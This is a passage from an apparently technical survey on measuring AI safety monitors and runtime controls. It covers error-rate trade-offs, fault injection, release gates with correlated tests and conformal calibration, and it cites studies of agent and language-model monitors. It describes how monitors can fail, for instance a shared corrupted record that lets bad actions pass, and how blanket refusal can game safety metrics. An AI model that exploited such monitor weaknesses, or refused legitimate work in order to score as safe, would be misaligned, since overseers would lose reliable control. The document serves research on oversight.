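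If $L = 9$, running everything and running nothing both score 0, and the monitor earns 837 of a possible 900 points, or 93%, which equals its Youden's index. The index therefore measures the monitor's value only when an operator without a monitor would be indifferent between those two constant policies. For other values of $L$, the operator should compare the monitor with whichever constant policy scores higher.

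The score depends on the mix of good and bad actions, so testers should weight their results to match the traffic they expect. If only 1% of the 1,000 actions were bad, the monitor would be worth having for values of $L$ between about 5 and 4,700. But a complete stop scores 0 whatever the mix, unlike under F1, so a test set full of attacks can't make it look good.

Scoring a rejection as zero assumes that the fallback takes no reviewer time and does no harm. If each rejection takes reviewer time worth half a point, the complete stop scores −500 an hour and the useful range becomes roughly 1.2 to 642. If blocking an action does active harm, such as keeping a crashed database offline, the rejection should carry its own penalty, and a complete stop could then score far below zero.

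### Risk-coverage curves

The metrics so far describe a monitor at one threshold, while a *risk-coverage curve* describes a risk score at all thresholds. The tester ranks the actions from least to most risky by the score, accepts a growing share of them, and plots the bad share of the accepted actions (the *selective risk*) against coverage. With a useful score, the curve starts near zero and rises to 10% when the monitor accepts everything. With a blind score, it is flat at 10%, apart from random variation. Selective risk is undefined at zero coverage, where the monitor rejects everything.

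Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. In the running example, the area is 10% for a blind score and about 0.5% for a perfect ranking, which isn't zero because the last 100 actions accepted must be bad. The area describes only the ranking, so it doesn't change if an operator moves the threshold until the monitor rejects everything. A report that gives the area should also give the threshold in use and its coverage.

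A more practical summary is the highest coverage at which the selective risk stays within the operator's limit. A blind score gets zero on this measure for any limit below 10%. The measure can also reveal a problem that is hard to see from AUROC, a popular metric. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad action gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the two bell curves in the section on score thresholds, AUROC is 0.996 in normal operation. When a fault leaves the curves one standard deviation apart, AUROC is still 0.76, but only 57 of the 900 good actions an hour can run under a 1% risk limit. At half a standard deviation, AUROC is 0.64 and about one good action a week can run under the same limit.

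Some metrics use a threshold set in advance so that the monitor can't reject everything. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that measures the share of invalid inputs a monitor rejects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of valid inputs. The running monitor gets 98% on this measure, and a blind score would get 5%. This is a fair way to compare scores, but if the operator uses a much stricter threshold than the test does, the metric won't show how many good actions the monitor blocks.

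### Accepted cases and all cases

Selective risk is the share of accepted actions that are bad, so it leaves out everything the monitor rejected. Suppose two monitors both have a selective risk of 1%, but one lets 892 good actions run each hour and the other lets 57 run. The first accepts 99% of all good actions and the second about 6%. A fair report gives both the selective risk and the share of good actions accepted, and identifies the denominator of each.

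Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, apply this discipline to the evaluation itself. They tested fault detection in a simulator with 24 components at three levels of demand, which makes 72 combinations. The simulated policy rarely used some components, so their procedure refused to score 17 combinations for lack of reference data and one more because the later data was too thin. Zhu and Chang count these 18 refusals as results in their own right. Counting them as successes would have made missing evidence look like good performance, and dropping them without mention would have hidden how much of the system went untested.

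When an agent needs several actions to finish a task, the most useful denominator is usually the number of tasks. If the monitor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each good action, and there is no fallback, only about 60% of ten-action tasks will finish. The operator should divide the number of tasks that finished without any bad action by the number of tasks users requested, so that a monitor that rejects everything scores zero.

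### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, developed a set of measures for monitors that check machine-learning perception, such as a car's pedestrian detector. The tester defines two scores for what happens after each prediction, one for safety ($S$) and one for progress on the system's task ($M$). The three measures are averages over the test cases:

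$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{monitored}} - S_{\text{unmonitored}}]$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{monitored}}]$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}[M_{\text{unmonitored}} - M_{\text{monitored}}]$$

Here "perfect" means a system whose perception model never errs. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, so reporting only those two gives no information about the work the monitor prevented.

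In the simplest version, an accepted bad case loses one safety point and a rejected good case loses one task point. The running monitor has a safety gain of 0.098, a residual hazard of 0.002 and an availability cost of 0.045. Rejecting everything gives 0.1, 0 and 0.9. Guerin and colleagues show that dividing each figure by the share of bad or good cases gives the familiar error rates, so this version adds no information. The measures become useful when the points lost reflect the consequences of each error.

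Guerin and colleagues showed how much this can matter in a driving simulator. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in front of a moving car. A monitor stops the car if the camera image loses contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels, and scored the monitor in two ways.

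| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed most of the hazard with little loss when judged frame by frame, but over whole runs it prevented only half of the accidents, which occurred in 15% of the runs, and cut driving time by 80%. The results differ because one false alarm ended the run. If false alarms fell at random on 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 frames. Guerin and colleagues assumed that a stopped car never starts again, which exaggerates the loss of driving time for a car that could drive on after a few seconds. The assumption is more realistic for a software agent that abandons a task when the monitor blocks one step.

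Guerin and colleagues' drone experiment tests a case where wrong rejections can reduce safety. A drone that has lost its position looks for a safe landing zone, and a monitor checks each candidate. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. When they counted only the unsafe zones that the monitor rejected, its safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard was 0.195. When they scored the place where the drone would actually land, the gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. For some images the gain was negative because the monitor had rejected a good zone. Coverage and selective risk can't measure this harm because they don't account for what happens after a rejection.

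Later researchers have adopted the measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to benchmark a monitor built from fuzzy-logic rules, and notes that unnecessary interventions make the perception system less available. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It defines safety gain as the share of dangerous images the monitor rejects, and availability cost as the share of safe images it rejects. A complete stop then has a safety gain of 1 and an availability cost of 1, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 under the earlier definitions, so readers can't compare figures between papers without checking the denominators.

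### Results by fault condition

An average over a long period can hide a complete stop, such as when a shared fault stops the system 5% of the time and the monitor works normally otherwise.

| Condition | Share of time | Over-rejection rate | Unsafe acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| Shared fault | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 9.75% | 1.9% |

A reader could easily take the overall over-rejection rate of 9.75% to mean that the monitor is slightly strict, and the unsafe acceptance rate has improved. The average also doesn't show how the stoppage was spread over time. Over 30 days, 5% of the time is 36 hours. This could be a three-minute stop every hour, which the reviewers in the backlog example would clear within the hour, or a single 36-hour stop, which they would need about three weeks to clear.

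An evaluation should report results separately for normal operation and for each kind of fault. For each condition, it should give both error rates, the coverage, the length of the longest stop and the recovery time. Recovery time should run from the end of the fault until the over-rejection rate is back to normal and the review queue is empty. A test that ends as soon as the fault does would miss both a backlog and a monitor that is stuck rejecting inputs.

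Serious shared faults are rare, so testers usually have to create them, a method called *fault injection*. The faults need to go into the components that monitors share. The panel of five checks, each of which accepts 20% of bad actions, requires four approvals. If testers corrupt one check so that it approves everything, 2.7% of bad actions pass, which looks tolerable. If they corrupt the record that all five rely on, every bad action can pass. Other useful tests would make the record unreadable, delay it, take a model provider offline or flood the reviewers with requests. Testers should keep submitting known good actions as well as bad ones throughout each test.

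Dario and colleagues injected faults by applying five kinds of image damage, including fog, blur and noise, at three levels of severity to 2,212 images. They left the data on the aircraft's position and angle unchanged, so a monitor that checks only those data could not detect the damage. This shows which layer of monitoring responds to which fault. The stress test of Semantic Quorum Assurance, by contrast, only resampled old verdicts, so it could not show how the validators would respond to a corrupted source.

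Separating the results by condition also prevents a mistaken diagnosis of over-rejection. Zhu and Chang ran a detector on 45 batches of data with no planted fault, 15 at each of three levels of demand. It raised an alarm on all 15 batches at low demand, none at medium demand and 14 at high demand. The detector's job was to report when conditions no longer matched its reference data, which came from medium demand, so its alarms at the other two levels were correct. They would have been false alarms if its job had been to report faults. If the three levels were pooled, the 29 alarms in 45 batches would look like a false-alarm rate of 64%.

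### What zero failures prove

Safety tests often end with no unsafe acceptances at all. If $n$ independent tests produce no failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a monitor rejects all 40 bad actions in a test, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad actions it accepts is 7.2%. A monitor that accepts 7.2% of bad actions would still reject all 40 one time in 20. The result is therefore weak evidence that a monitor accepts no more than 2% of bad actions. Supporting that limit would take 149 tests without a failure, and supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000.

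A monitor that rejects everything passes any number of such tests. Adding just 40 good actions fixes this. If the monitor accepts them all, its over-rejection rate is also below about 7% at the same confidence. The formula also gives a lower bound when a monitor rejects every good action. In He and Yu's pilot, strict verification admitted none of the 19 repairs that the incidents called for. If those cases were independent, the over-rejection rate for such repairs was at least 85% at the same confidence.

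Independence is often the weakest assumption. If every pair of tests has a correlation of $\rho$, perhaps because they use the same template or the same database, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 40 tests and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of tests, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is about 8, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 7% to about 31%. However many more tests of the same kind the team runs, the effective number never exceeds 10, and the limit never falls below about 26%. These limits are approximate, because the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ concerns the precision of averages rather than rare events.

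When a test produces no failures, the team also cannot estimate the correlation between failures from it and has to judge that correlation from what the tests have in common. Zhu and Chang simulated about 3.5 million episodes but based their main safety claim on only 20 physical components, because episodes involving the same component are not independent evidence. They found no false detection in any of the 20 and reported an upper limit of 13.9%, below the 20% they had set in advance. Counting each component separately at each level of demand would have given 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, which they present only as a description.

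A rare shared fault may not occur during testing. In the example where a corrupted record causes all five checks to approve 2% of bad actions, a random sample of 40 bad actions has a 45% chance of containing none that trigger the fault. If the record was sound throughout the test, the sample can't contain any. In that case, deliberately corrupting the record once is much more useful than sampling more actions under the same conditions.

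Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged the work that their completion checks were supposed to verify, repaired the checks that missed the damage, and then measured the repaired checks. The checks wrongly accepted none of 209 damaged items, which implies an upper limit of 1.8% on the wrong acceptance rate. When they froze the checks and introduced new kinds of damage, the rate was 23.3%. The calculation behind the 1.8% limit was correct, but it applied only to the kinds of damage that had guided the repairs. A team that tunes a monitor on its injected faults should therefore reserve some kinds of fault for the final test.

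### Tests for over-rejection in agent-safety research

Many safety benchmarks for language models contain only requests that the model should refuse. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) consists of 2,635 harmful requests in law, finance and medicine, such as asking how to leak a client's information without getting caught. Two other models rate each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Hui and colleagues recognise that a model could get a near-perfect score by answering "I cannot help" every time, and call this a "degenerate setup".

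They therefore also tested the models on harmless requests and saw no clear rise in wrongful refusals. Models trained specifically for safety refused slightly more of them, but the increase was below 0.3%. This is good evidence that the leading models did not get their scores by refusing everything. The main ranking still uses the harmfulness scores alone, so a reader has to check the appendix to rule out blanket refusal by a particular model. The tests also cover only a model's own refusals in conversation, not how often a separate monitor blocks a good action or what it does when its sources fail.

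Research on agents that act in the physical world has a similar gap between safety figures and usefulness figures. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a layer of controls that checks a simulated robot's actions before and during execution. Over 1,000 trials, it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It also reduced how often the robot carried on unsafely after conditions changed, from 100% of cases to 22.2%. A layer that halted every action would score 100% and 0% on these measures. Qin and colleagues also report that 90.7% of recoveries succeeded, which a permanent halt presumably could not achieve, and they varied the detector's sensitivity to show that better detection reduces continued work. But none of these headline figures gives the share of authorised actions that the controls blocked. In their main tests of Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu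 avoided this gap by reporting both error rates for every design.

### Counterfactual replay of alarms

An alarm can be accurate and still not be worth acting on, because the response may come too late or be worse than the failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robot arms. The software saved the complete state of the simulation at regular points during each attempt at a task, so that it could try different responses from the same state. It ran 128,340 continuations from 1,562 attempts. In each, the robot either carried on or performed a scripted recovery, in which it paused, sometimes released its grip, and pulled back.

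The value of an alarm depended heavily on which responses were available. In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 had a saved point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded. When the scripted recovery was also an option, 34 had such a point. But in simulations with a deliberately weakened robot, the recovery script succeeded less often than carrying on.

They also calculated when it pays to respond to an alarm by stopping the attempt and resetting the robot. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the share of those failures that the monitor catches, $s$ the average saving from stopping a failed attempt early, and $k$ the cost of stopping an attempt that would have succeeded. Their condition for breaking even can be written as a limit on the false-alarm rate:

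$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,s}{k}$$

One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's arm had not moved much for a while. In 1,000 attempts, about 137 would fail, and the monitor would catch 121 of them. Each catch saved about 0.09 of the time a reset takes, so together the catches saved the time of about 11 resets. Each false alarm lost the time of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to reset and try again. The monitor would therefore save time overall only if it raised fewer than about 9 false alarms in the 863 successful attempts, a rate of 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, so acting on its alarms took more time than ignoring them. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would save time only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%.

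Standard metrics barely revealed this. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged real monitors by five measures of detection and timing, and 61 of 75 verdicts were favourable. When they compared the cost of acting on the alarms with the cost of never intervening, none of 15 verdicts favoured the monitor. The verdicts overlap, so they should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. The detection results were good partly because every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so counting elapsed steps alone could separate failures from successes perfectly.

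The baseline also mattered. Five of the 15 verdicts were favourable against random alarms, but so were all four verdicts on a monitor whose score the researchers had deliberately reversed. Beating random alarms is therefore too easy a test. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm, which is the opposite extreme from a complete stop.

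These results come from simulations in which a failed attempt wasted time but broke nothing. The loss $L$ in the score above was therefore small, which favours letting everything run. If failures could injure someone, $s$ would be much larger and the operator could accept many more false alarms. Failures were also fairly rare. In a weaker system that failed 34% of the time, one monitor slightly reduced the number of resets per completed task. The estimates are less certain than they would be if every attempt were independent, because the tasks were variants of only ten basic ones. For the monitor that watched for lack of movement, grouping the variants by basic task widened the 95% range for the extra resets per completed task from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

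Engineers could apply the method to a monitor of software actions wherever they can restore a copy of the system. If the monitor blocked a database failover, they could run the failover on one copy where the primary has crashed and on another where only the network has failed. This would show how much harm the block prevents or causes in each situation. To judge the monitor's decision, they would still need to know which situation the real database was in, or how often each one occurs.

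## Choosing how strict the monitor should be

An operator who knows both error rates at every setting still has to decide which setting to use.

### Limits on both errors

Let $\lambda$ be the setting, such as a score threshold, and let $r(\lambda)$ and $u(\lambda)$ be the over-rejection and unsafe acceptance rates it produces. The operator then solves a constrained problem:

$$\min_\lambda\ r(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u(\lambda)\le\alpha,\quad r(\lambda)\le\beta$$

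Here $\alpha$ is the safety limit and $\beta$ the usability limit. Without the usability limit, rejecting everything always qualifies, so a search over settings finds an answer even for a worthless monitor. Any $\beta$ below 100% rules that out. An operator can also reverse the problem and minimise unsafe acceptance while keeping over-rejection below $\beta$. Statisticians call such problems Neyman-Pearson classification. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that they worked out minimum sample sizes for its thresholds before anyone monitored language models.

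Measuring the over-rejection rate requires labelled actions. A minimum coverage is easier to check, because software can count accepted actions without knowing which were good. But coverage also falls when more proposals are bad. If an attacker sends 9,000 bad proposals in an hour on top of the usual 900 good ones, a monitor that works as well as before accepts only 10% of the total. The over-rejection rate is therefore a better basis for choosing the setting, and coverage is more useful as a live warning.

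In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, Li (2026) works out what a minimum coverage adds to a risk limit. A security team's software either assigns an alert to an attack technique or passes it to an analyst. Li limits $R$, the share of all alerts that the software handles automatically and gets wrong. Software can stay within this limit even if it gets every alert it handles wrong, as long as it handles very few. The running monitor accepts 2 bad actions out of 1,000 proposals, so its $R$ is 0.2%. A monitor that accepted only two actions an hour, both bad, would have the same $R$.

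Li then requires the share of alerts handled automatically, $A$, to be at least $\rho$. The share of all alerts handled automatically and correctly, $A-R$, is then at least $\rho-\alpha$, and the error rate among alerts handled automatically, $R/A$, is at most $\alpha/\rho$. For a safety monitor with an error limit $\alpha$ of 0.2% and a minimum coverage $\rho$ of 80%, at least 79.8% of proposals are good actions that run, and at most 0.25% of accepted actions are bad.

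### Four settings compared

Suppose the monitor in the running example has four settings. $L$ is again the loss from a bad acceptance relative to the value of a good one.

| Setting | Over-rejection rate | Unsafe acceptance rate | Good actions run per hour | Bad actions run per hour | Best when $L$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 10% | 891 | 10 | 0.1 to 4.5 |
| Standard | 5% | 2% | 855 | 2 | 4.5 to 90 |
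| Strict | 20% | 0.5% | 720 | 0.5 | 90 to 1,440 |
| Complete stop | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | above 1,440 |

The boundaries come from comparing neighbouring settings. Moving from lenient to standard blocks 36 more good actions and 8 more bad ones, or 4.5 good actions for each bad one. Moving from standard to strict costs 90 good actions for each bad one, and moving from strict to a complete stop costs 1,440. (Below 0.1, the operator would do better without a monitor.)

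With a safety limit of 1% and a usability limit of 50%, an operator would choose the strict setting. That choice makes sense only if allowing one bad action is as harmful as rejecting 90 to 1,440 good ones. An operator who thinks it is as harmful as rejecting about 20 has set the safety limit too low.

Often nobody knows $L$ precisely. If it could be anywhere from 50 to 200, the strict setting is the safer guess, because it loses at most 60 points an hour compared with the best choice, while the standard setting loses up to 165.

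The boundaries also depend on the share of proposals that are bad. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were bad, each stricter setting would stop far fewer bad actions, and the boundaries would rise to about 50, 990 and 15,840. A monitor set to strict because $L$ is 200 should then go back to standard. A fixed limit on the unsafe acceptance rate would keep it at strict, because that rate doesn't depend on how many proposals are bad.

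### When no setting meets both limits

Suppose the operator limits unsafe acceptance to 1% and over-rejection to 10%. None of the four settings meets both limits. The selection procedure should then report that no setting qualifies and list the nearest alternatives. One has 0.5% unsafe acceptance and 20% over-rejection, and the other has 2% unsafe acceptance and 5% over-rejection. The operator can relax a limit, improve the monitor or stop the system.

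Stopping the system may still be right, as it was under the cost rule when the monitor was blind and mistakes were serious. The usability limit ensures that a person makes that decision. If the software instead falls back on its strictest setting, the system stops without anyone deciding that it should.

A failure report is more useful if it also gives the cause. Li compares three figures for each classifier: the share of alerts it handles at its calibrated threshold, the highest share it could handle at any threshold that meets the risk limit, and the highest share it could handle with no risk limit. The table shows these figures for the three weakest of 18 combinations of language model and dataset, with a risk limit of 5%.

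| Model and dataset | Calibrated threshold | Best within the risk limit | Best ignoring risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CIC-IDS-2018 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 9B, RT-IoT2022 | 11.1% | 12.2% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, CIC-IDS-2018 | 55.2% | 63.7% | 91.5% |

If the team requires the software to handle half of all alerts, the third classifier passes, but the first two fail at any threshold, and only a better classifier or a looser risk limit would help. If the team requires 60%, the third classifier fails with its calibrated threshold, but Li found a better threshold using only the calibration data. With that threshold, the software handled 60.5% of the test alerts with a risk of 3.6%.

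A classifier can also decline every alert by accident. In an earlier version of the analysis, Li reported that LightGBM, a conventional classifier, did this, and treated it as a basic limit of that classifier. Li then retrained it 20 times with different random seeds. None of the retrained versions declined every alert, and each handled about 95% of alerts correctly. Li withdrew the claim and now attributes the original result to a one-off fault in training. Retraining a monitor takes less work than replacing it, so it is worth trying first.

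### Correlated tests in a release gate

AI developers face the same choice when they decide which models to release. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, analyses a gate that runs $k$ automated tests on every candidate model and releases those that pass at least $r$. Many teams require a pass on every test. Pollanen asks what share of released models are good (the gate's *precision*) and what share of good models the gate releases.

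In the main example, each test wrongly passes 30% of flawed models and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. There are 1,000 flawed candidates and only 10 good ones, and the target precision is $\tau = 99\%$. If $q$ is the share of flawed models that the gate releases, $\sigma$ the share of good ones, and $\Omega = 100$ the ratio of flawed to good candidates, the target requires

$$\frac{q}{\sigma}\le\frac{1-\tau}{\tau\,\Omega}\approx 0.0001$$

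The gate must therefore be about 10,000 times as likely to release a good model as a flawed one.

To let the tests err together, Pollanen gives each model $i$ a hidden trait $\theta_i$. For a flawed model, the trait measures how well the flaw escapes the whole set of tests, and for a good model, how clearly the tests recognise its quality. The model's score on test $j$ is

$$S_{ij}=\sqrt{\rho}\,\theta_i+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

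where $\theta_i$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are independent standard normal variables, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is separate noise for each test. The model passes if the score exceeds a cut-off, which Pollanen sets separately for good and flawed models to match the 5% and 30% error rates. The correlation $\rho$ is between hidden scores within one class of models. The correlation between pass-or-fail results is usually lower. For tests that half the models pass, a $\rho$ of 0.5 gives a correlation of one third between results.

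Once $\theta_i$ is fixed, the tests are independent and the model passes each one with probability $\pi(\theta_i)$, so it passes all $k$ with probability $\pi(\theta_i)^k$. Because $\pi(\theta_i)$ is below 1 even for the best model, the chance of passing every test shrinks towards zero as the team adds tests. With independent tests, a good model passes all of 8 tests 66% of the time, but all of 80 tests only 1.7% of the time. A flawed model's chance shrinks faster, so precision climbs towards 100% while the gate rejects nearly every good model.

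Correlation raises the number of tests needed. The table shows how many tests a gate that requires every pass needs to reach 99% precision.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Tests needed | Good models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

If one test misses a flaw, the next is likely to miss it too, so each extra test removes fewer flawed models but still fails some good ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the gate reaches its precision target by rejecting more than 90% of good models.

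The loss of good models comes from requiring a pass on every test, not from the number of tests. With 80 independent tests, requiring only 41 passes meets the 99% target and keeps almost every good model. At a correlation of 0.1, requiring 64 passes keeps 99% of good models. At 0.3, only requiring all 80 passes meets the target, and that keeps 28% of good models. At 0.5, no rule based on 80 tests meets the target.

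Pollanen proves that if the correlation is the same for good and flawed models, requiring more passes always raises precision. A team that looks only at precision will therefore require every pass. With 20 independent tests, precision rounds to 100.0% whether the rule requires 17 passes or all 20, but requiring 17 keeps 98% of good models, while requiring all 20 keeps only 36%. Pollanen recommends the most lenient rule that meets the target. If no rule meets it, the procedure returns "infeasible" instead of defaulting to the strictest rule.

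Adding tests eventually works in this model because each test has some chance of catching any flaw. But when the five checks relied on one corrupted record, the error rate could not fall below 2%, however many checks were added. A team therefore needs to know how its tests fail together as well as how strongly their results correlate.

In a second example, the team assumes a correlation of 0.2 when the true value is 0.4. It has 500 saved versions of a model, of which about 10 are good, and 12 tests with the same error rates as before.

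| Passes required | Correlation | Good models released | Flawed models released | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.2 (assumed) | 6.2 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.4 (true) | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.2 (assumed) | 8.6 | 2.3 | 79% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.4 (true) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 40% |

Even under the team's assumed correlation, no rule reaches 99%, so releasing models under the strictest rule means accepting a lower standard. Under the true correlation, that rule releases about ten times as many flawed models as the team expects. Precision is 32 percentage points lower than expected, about twice the loss from dropping one required pass under the assumed correlation. A plan for a larger set of tests would also fall far short, since reaching 99% would take 22 tests at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4.

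These figures come from a simple model, not from measurements of real releases. The model gives every test the same error rates and has only one hidden trait, whereas real tests may share several separate weaknesses.

Pollanen also describes a way to certify a gate without assuming any form of correlation between tests. The team lists $J$ candidate rules in advance and collects labelled good and flawed models that resemble future candidates. For each rule, it computes an upper limit $U$ on the share of flawed models released and a lower limit $G$ on the share of good models kept. Each limit may be wrong with probability at most $\delta/2J$, so all of them hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The precision is then at least

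$$\frac{G}{G+\Omega\,U}$$

and the team can choose the most lenient rule for which this figure reaches the target.

When good candidates are rare, certifying 99% precision can take more data than most developers could collect. With 20 rules, $\delta = 5\%$ and a gate that keeps at least 30% of good models, it takes about 221,000 labelled flawed models, and the gate must release none of them. For a gate that keeps 9.7% of good models, it takes about 682,000.

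A monitor of actions may need far less data, because most proposed actions are good. The running example has nine good proposals for each bad one. Suppose the operator wants at most 1% of accepted actions to be bad and has already shown that the monitor accepts at least 90% of good ones. With the same $\delta$ and number of rules, 79 labelled bad actions are enough if the monitor accepts none of them, or 200 if it accepts four.

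### Guarantees from calibration data

Pollanen's certificate is a simple case of a general method for choosing the settings of machine-learning systems. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method. The operator lists candidate settings and tests each one on labelled calibration data. Each test computes a p-value, the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the setting broke the limit. The setting passes if its p-value is small enough. After a correction for the number of settings tested, the probability that every passing setting meets the limit is at least $1-\delta$.

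Suppose the limit on unsafe acceptance is 5%, $\delta = 10\%$, and the standard setting accepts 4 of 200 labelled bad actions. If its true rate were 5%, it would accept 4 or fewer only 2.6% of the time, so its p-value is 2.6%. Tested alone, the setting passes because 2.6% is below 10%. If it is one of 20 settings and the operator divides $\delta$ equally among them, the threshold drops to 0.5% and the setting fails. The operator can instead use the full 10% for each test by testing the settings in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stopping at the first failure.

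A setting that rejects everything easily passes the safety test, and a procedure that lists only the settings that meet the safety limit may return nothing else. To prevent this, the operator can also test a limit on over-rejection and use the larger of the two p-values, so that rejecting everything always fails. If no setting passes both tests, the method returns an empty list, which clearly shows the operator that it failed.

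Angelopoulos and colleagues, for example, set limits on two such errors for an image classifier that either rejected a picture as unlike its training data or returned a set of possible labels. They required it to reject at most 5% of familiar pictures and to leave out the true label for at most 1% of the pictures it accepted. Using 8,000 calibration pictures, they found settings that met both limits and still rejected more than 99% of the unfamiliar pictures in a separate test.

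When the limit is on the bad share of accepted actions, only accepted calibration cases count as evidence. With a 1% limit and $\delta = 10\%$, a setting that accepts no bad actions needs at least 230 accepted cases to pass. Very strict settings accept too few cases to pass, so if the operator tests from strictest to most lenient, the first test fails and the search ends before it reaches a useful setting. In an experiment with a classifier that could abstain, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold with fewer than 25 accepted cases "to avoid degeneracy".

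*Conformal risk control* is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It limits the expected loss, averaged over possible calibration sets, so a particular calibration can still produce a threshold that breaks the limit. For a limit $\alpha$ on unsafe acceptance and $n$ labelled bad actions, it chooses the most lenient threshold at which the number accepted, $a$, satisfies

$$\frac{a+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

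With 199 bad actions and a 2% limit, the threshold may accept up to 3 of them. With only 40 bad actions, the left side is at least 1/41, or 2.4%, so no threshold qualifies, not even one that rejects everything. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) excludes this case by requiring a large enough sample. A programmer still has to handle it, and code that falls back on the strictest threshold will stop the system merely because the calibration set was small.

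*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states the theory's assumption that the most conservative action always meets the target, so a solution always exists when the sample is large enough. For a monitor, the most conservative action is to reject everything, so the guarantee holds even for a blind score.

The method also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition, the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount. The unsafe acceptance rate meets the condition, but the share of accepted actions that are unsafe may not, because a stricter threshold can remove more safe actions than unsafe ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such losses if the chosen threshold is stable, which roughly means that changing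 one calibration case changes the threshold little. Learn then Test does not require the condition.

### CRC Monitor

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to language models as they generate text. A second model, the verifier, scores the text's safety after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. One version, CRC Monitor, sets the threshold by conformal risk control. Another uses a stricter bound that holds with high probability, but its threshold is more cautious and it usually needs more calibration data.

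Their main experiments limit false alarms, which correspond to over-rejection. A monitor that never raises an alarm would trivially meet this limit. The calibration avoids this solution by choosing the highest threshold within the limit, so the monitor catches as many unsafe outputs as the limit allows.

How many bad actions the monitor catches depends heavily on the verifier. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports results with false alarms limited to 20%. On one set of harmful conversations, using a verifier the researchers had trained for the task, CRC Monitor detected almost 99.5% of harmful outputs. On another, with a general-purpose verifier, it detected 32%, while a more complex monitor that uses the whole history of scores detected 54%. In the running example, a monitor that blocked 20% of good actions and missed 68% of bad ones would still meet the limit on false alarms, but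 it would block 180 good actions an hour and let 68 bad ones run.

Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated the monitor in reverse, to limit the share of wrong mathematics solutions it missed. The monitor stayed within the limit, but it raised many false alarms when they set the limit low. They know of no other tool for monitoring language models that guarantees a limit on missed detections, which safety teams usually want.

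A better score can improve the trade-off between detection and false alarms, while calibration only selects a point on that trade-off. Another test on mathematics problems replaced the verifier with the writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%.

### Correlated calibration data

All these guarantees depend on how the operator collected the calibration cases. Learn then Test assumes the cases are independent and come from one distribution. Conformal risk control assumes they are *exchangeable* with future cases, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Shared faults can violate both assumptions.

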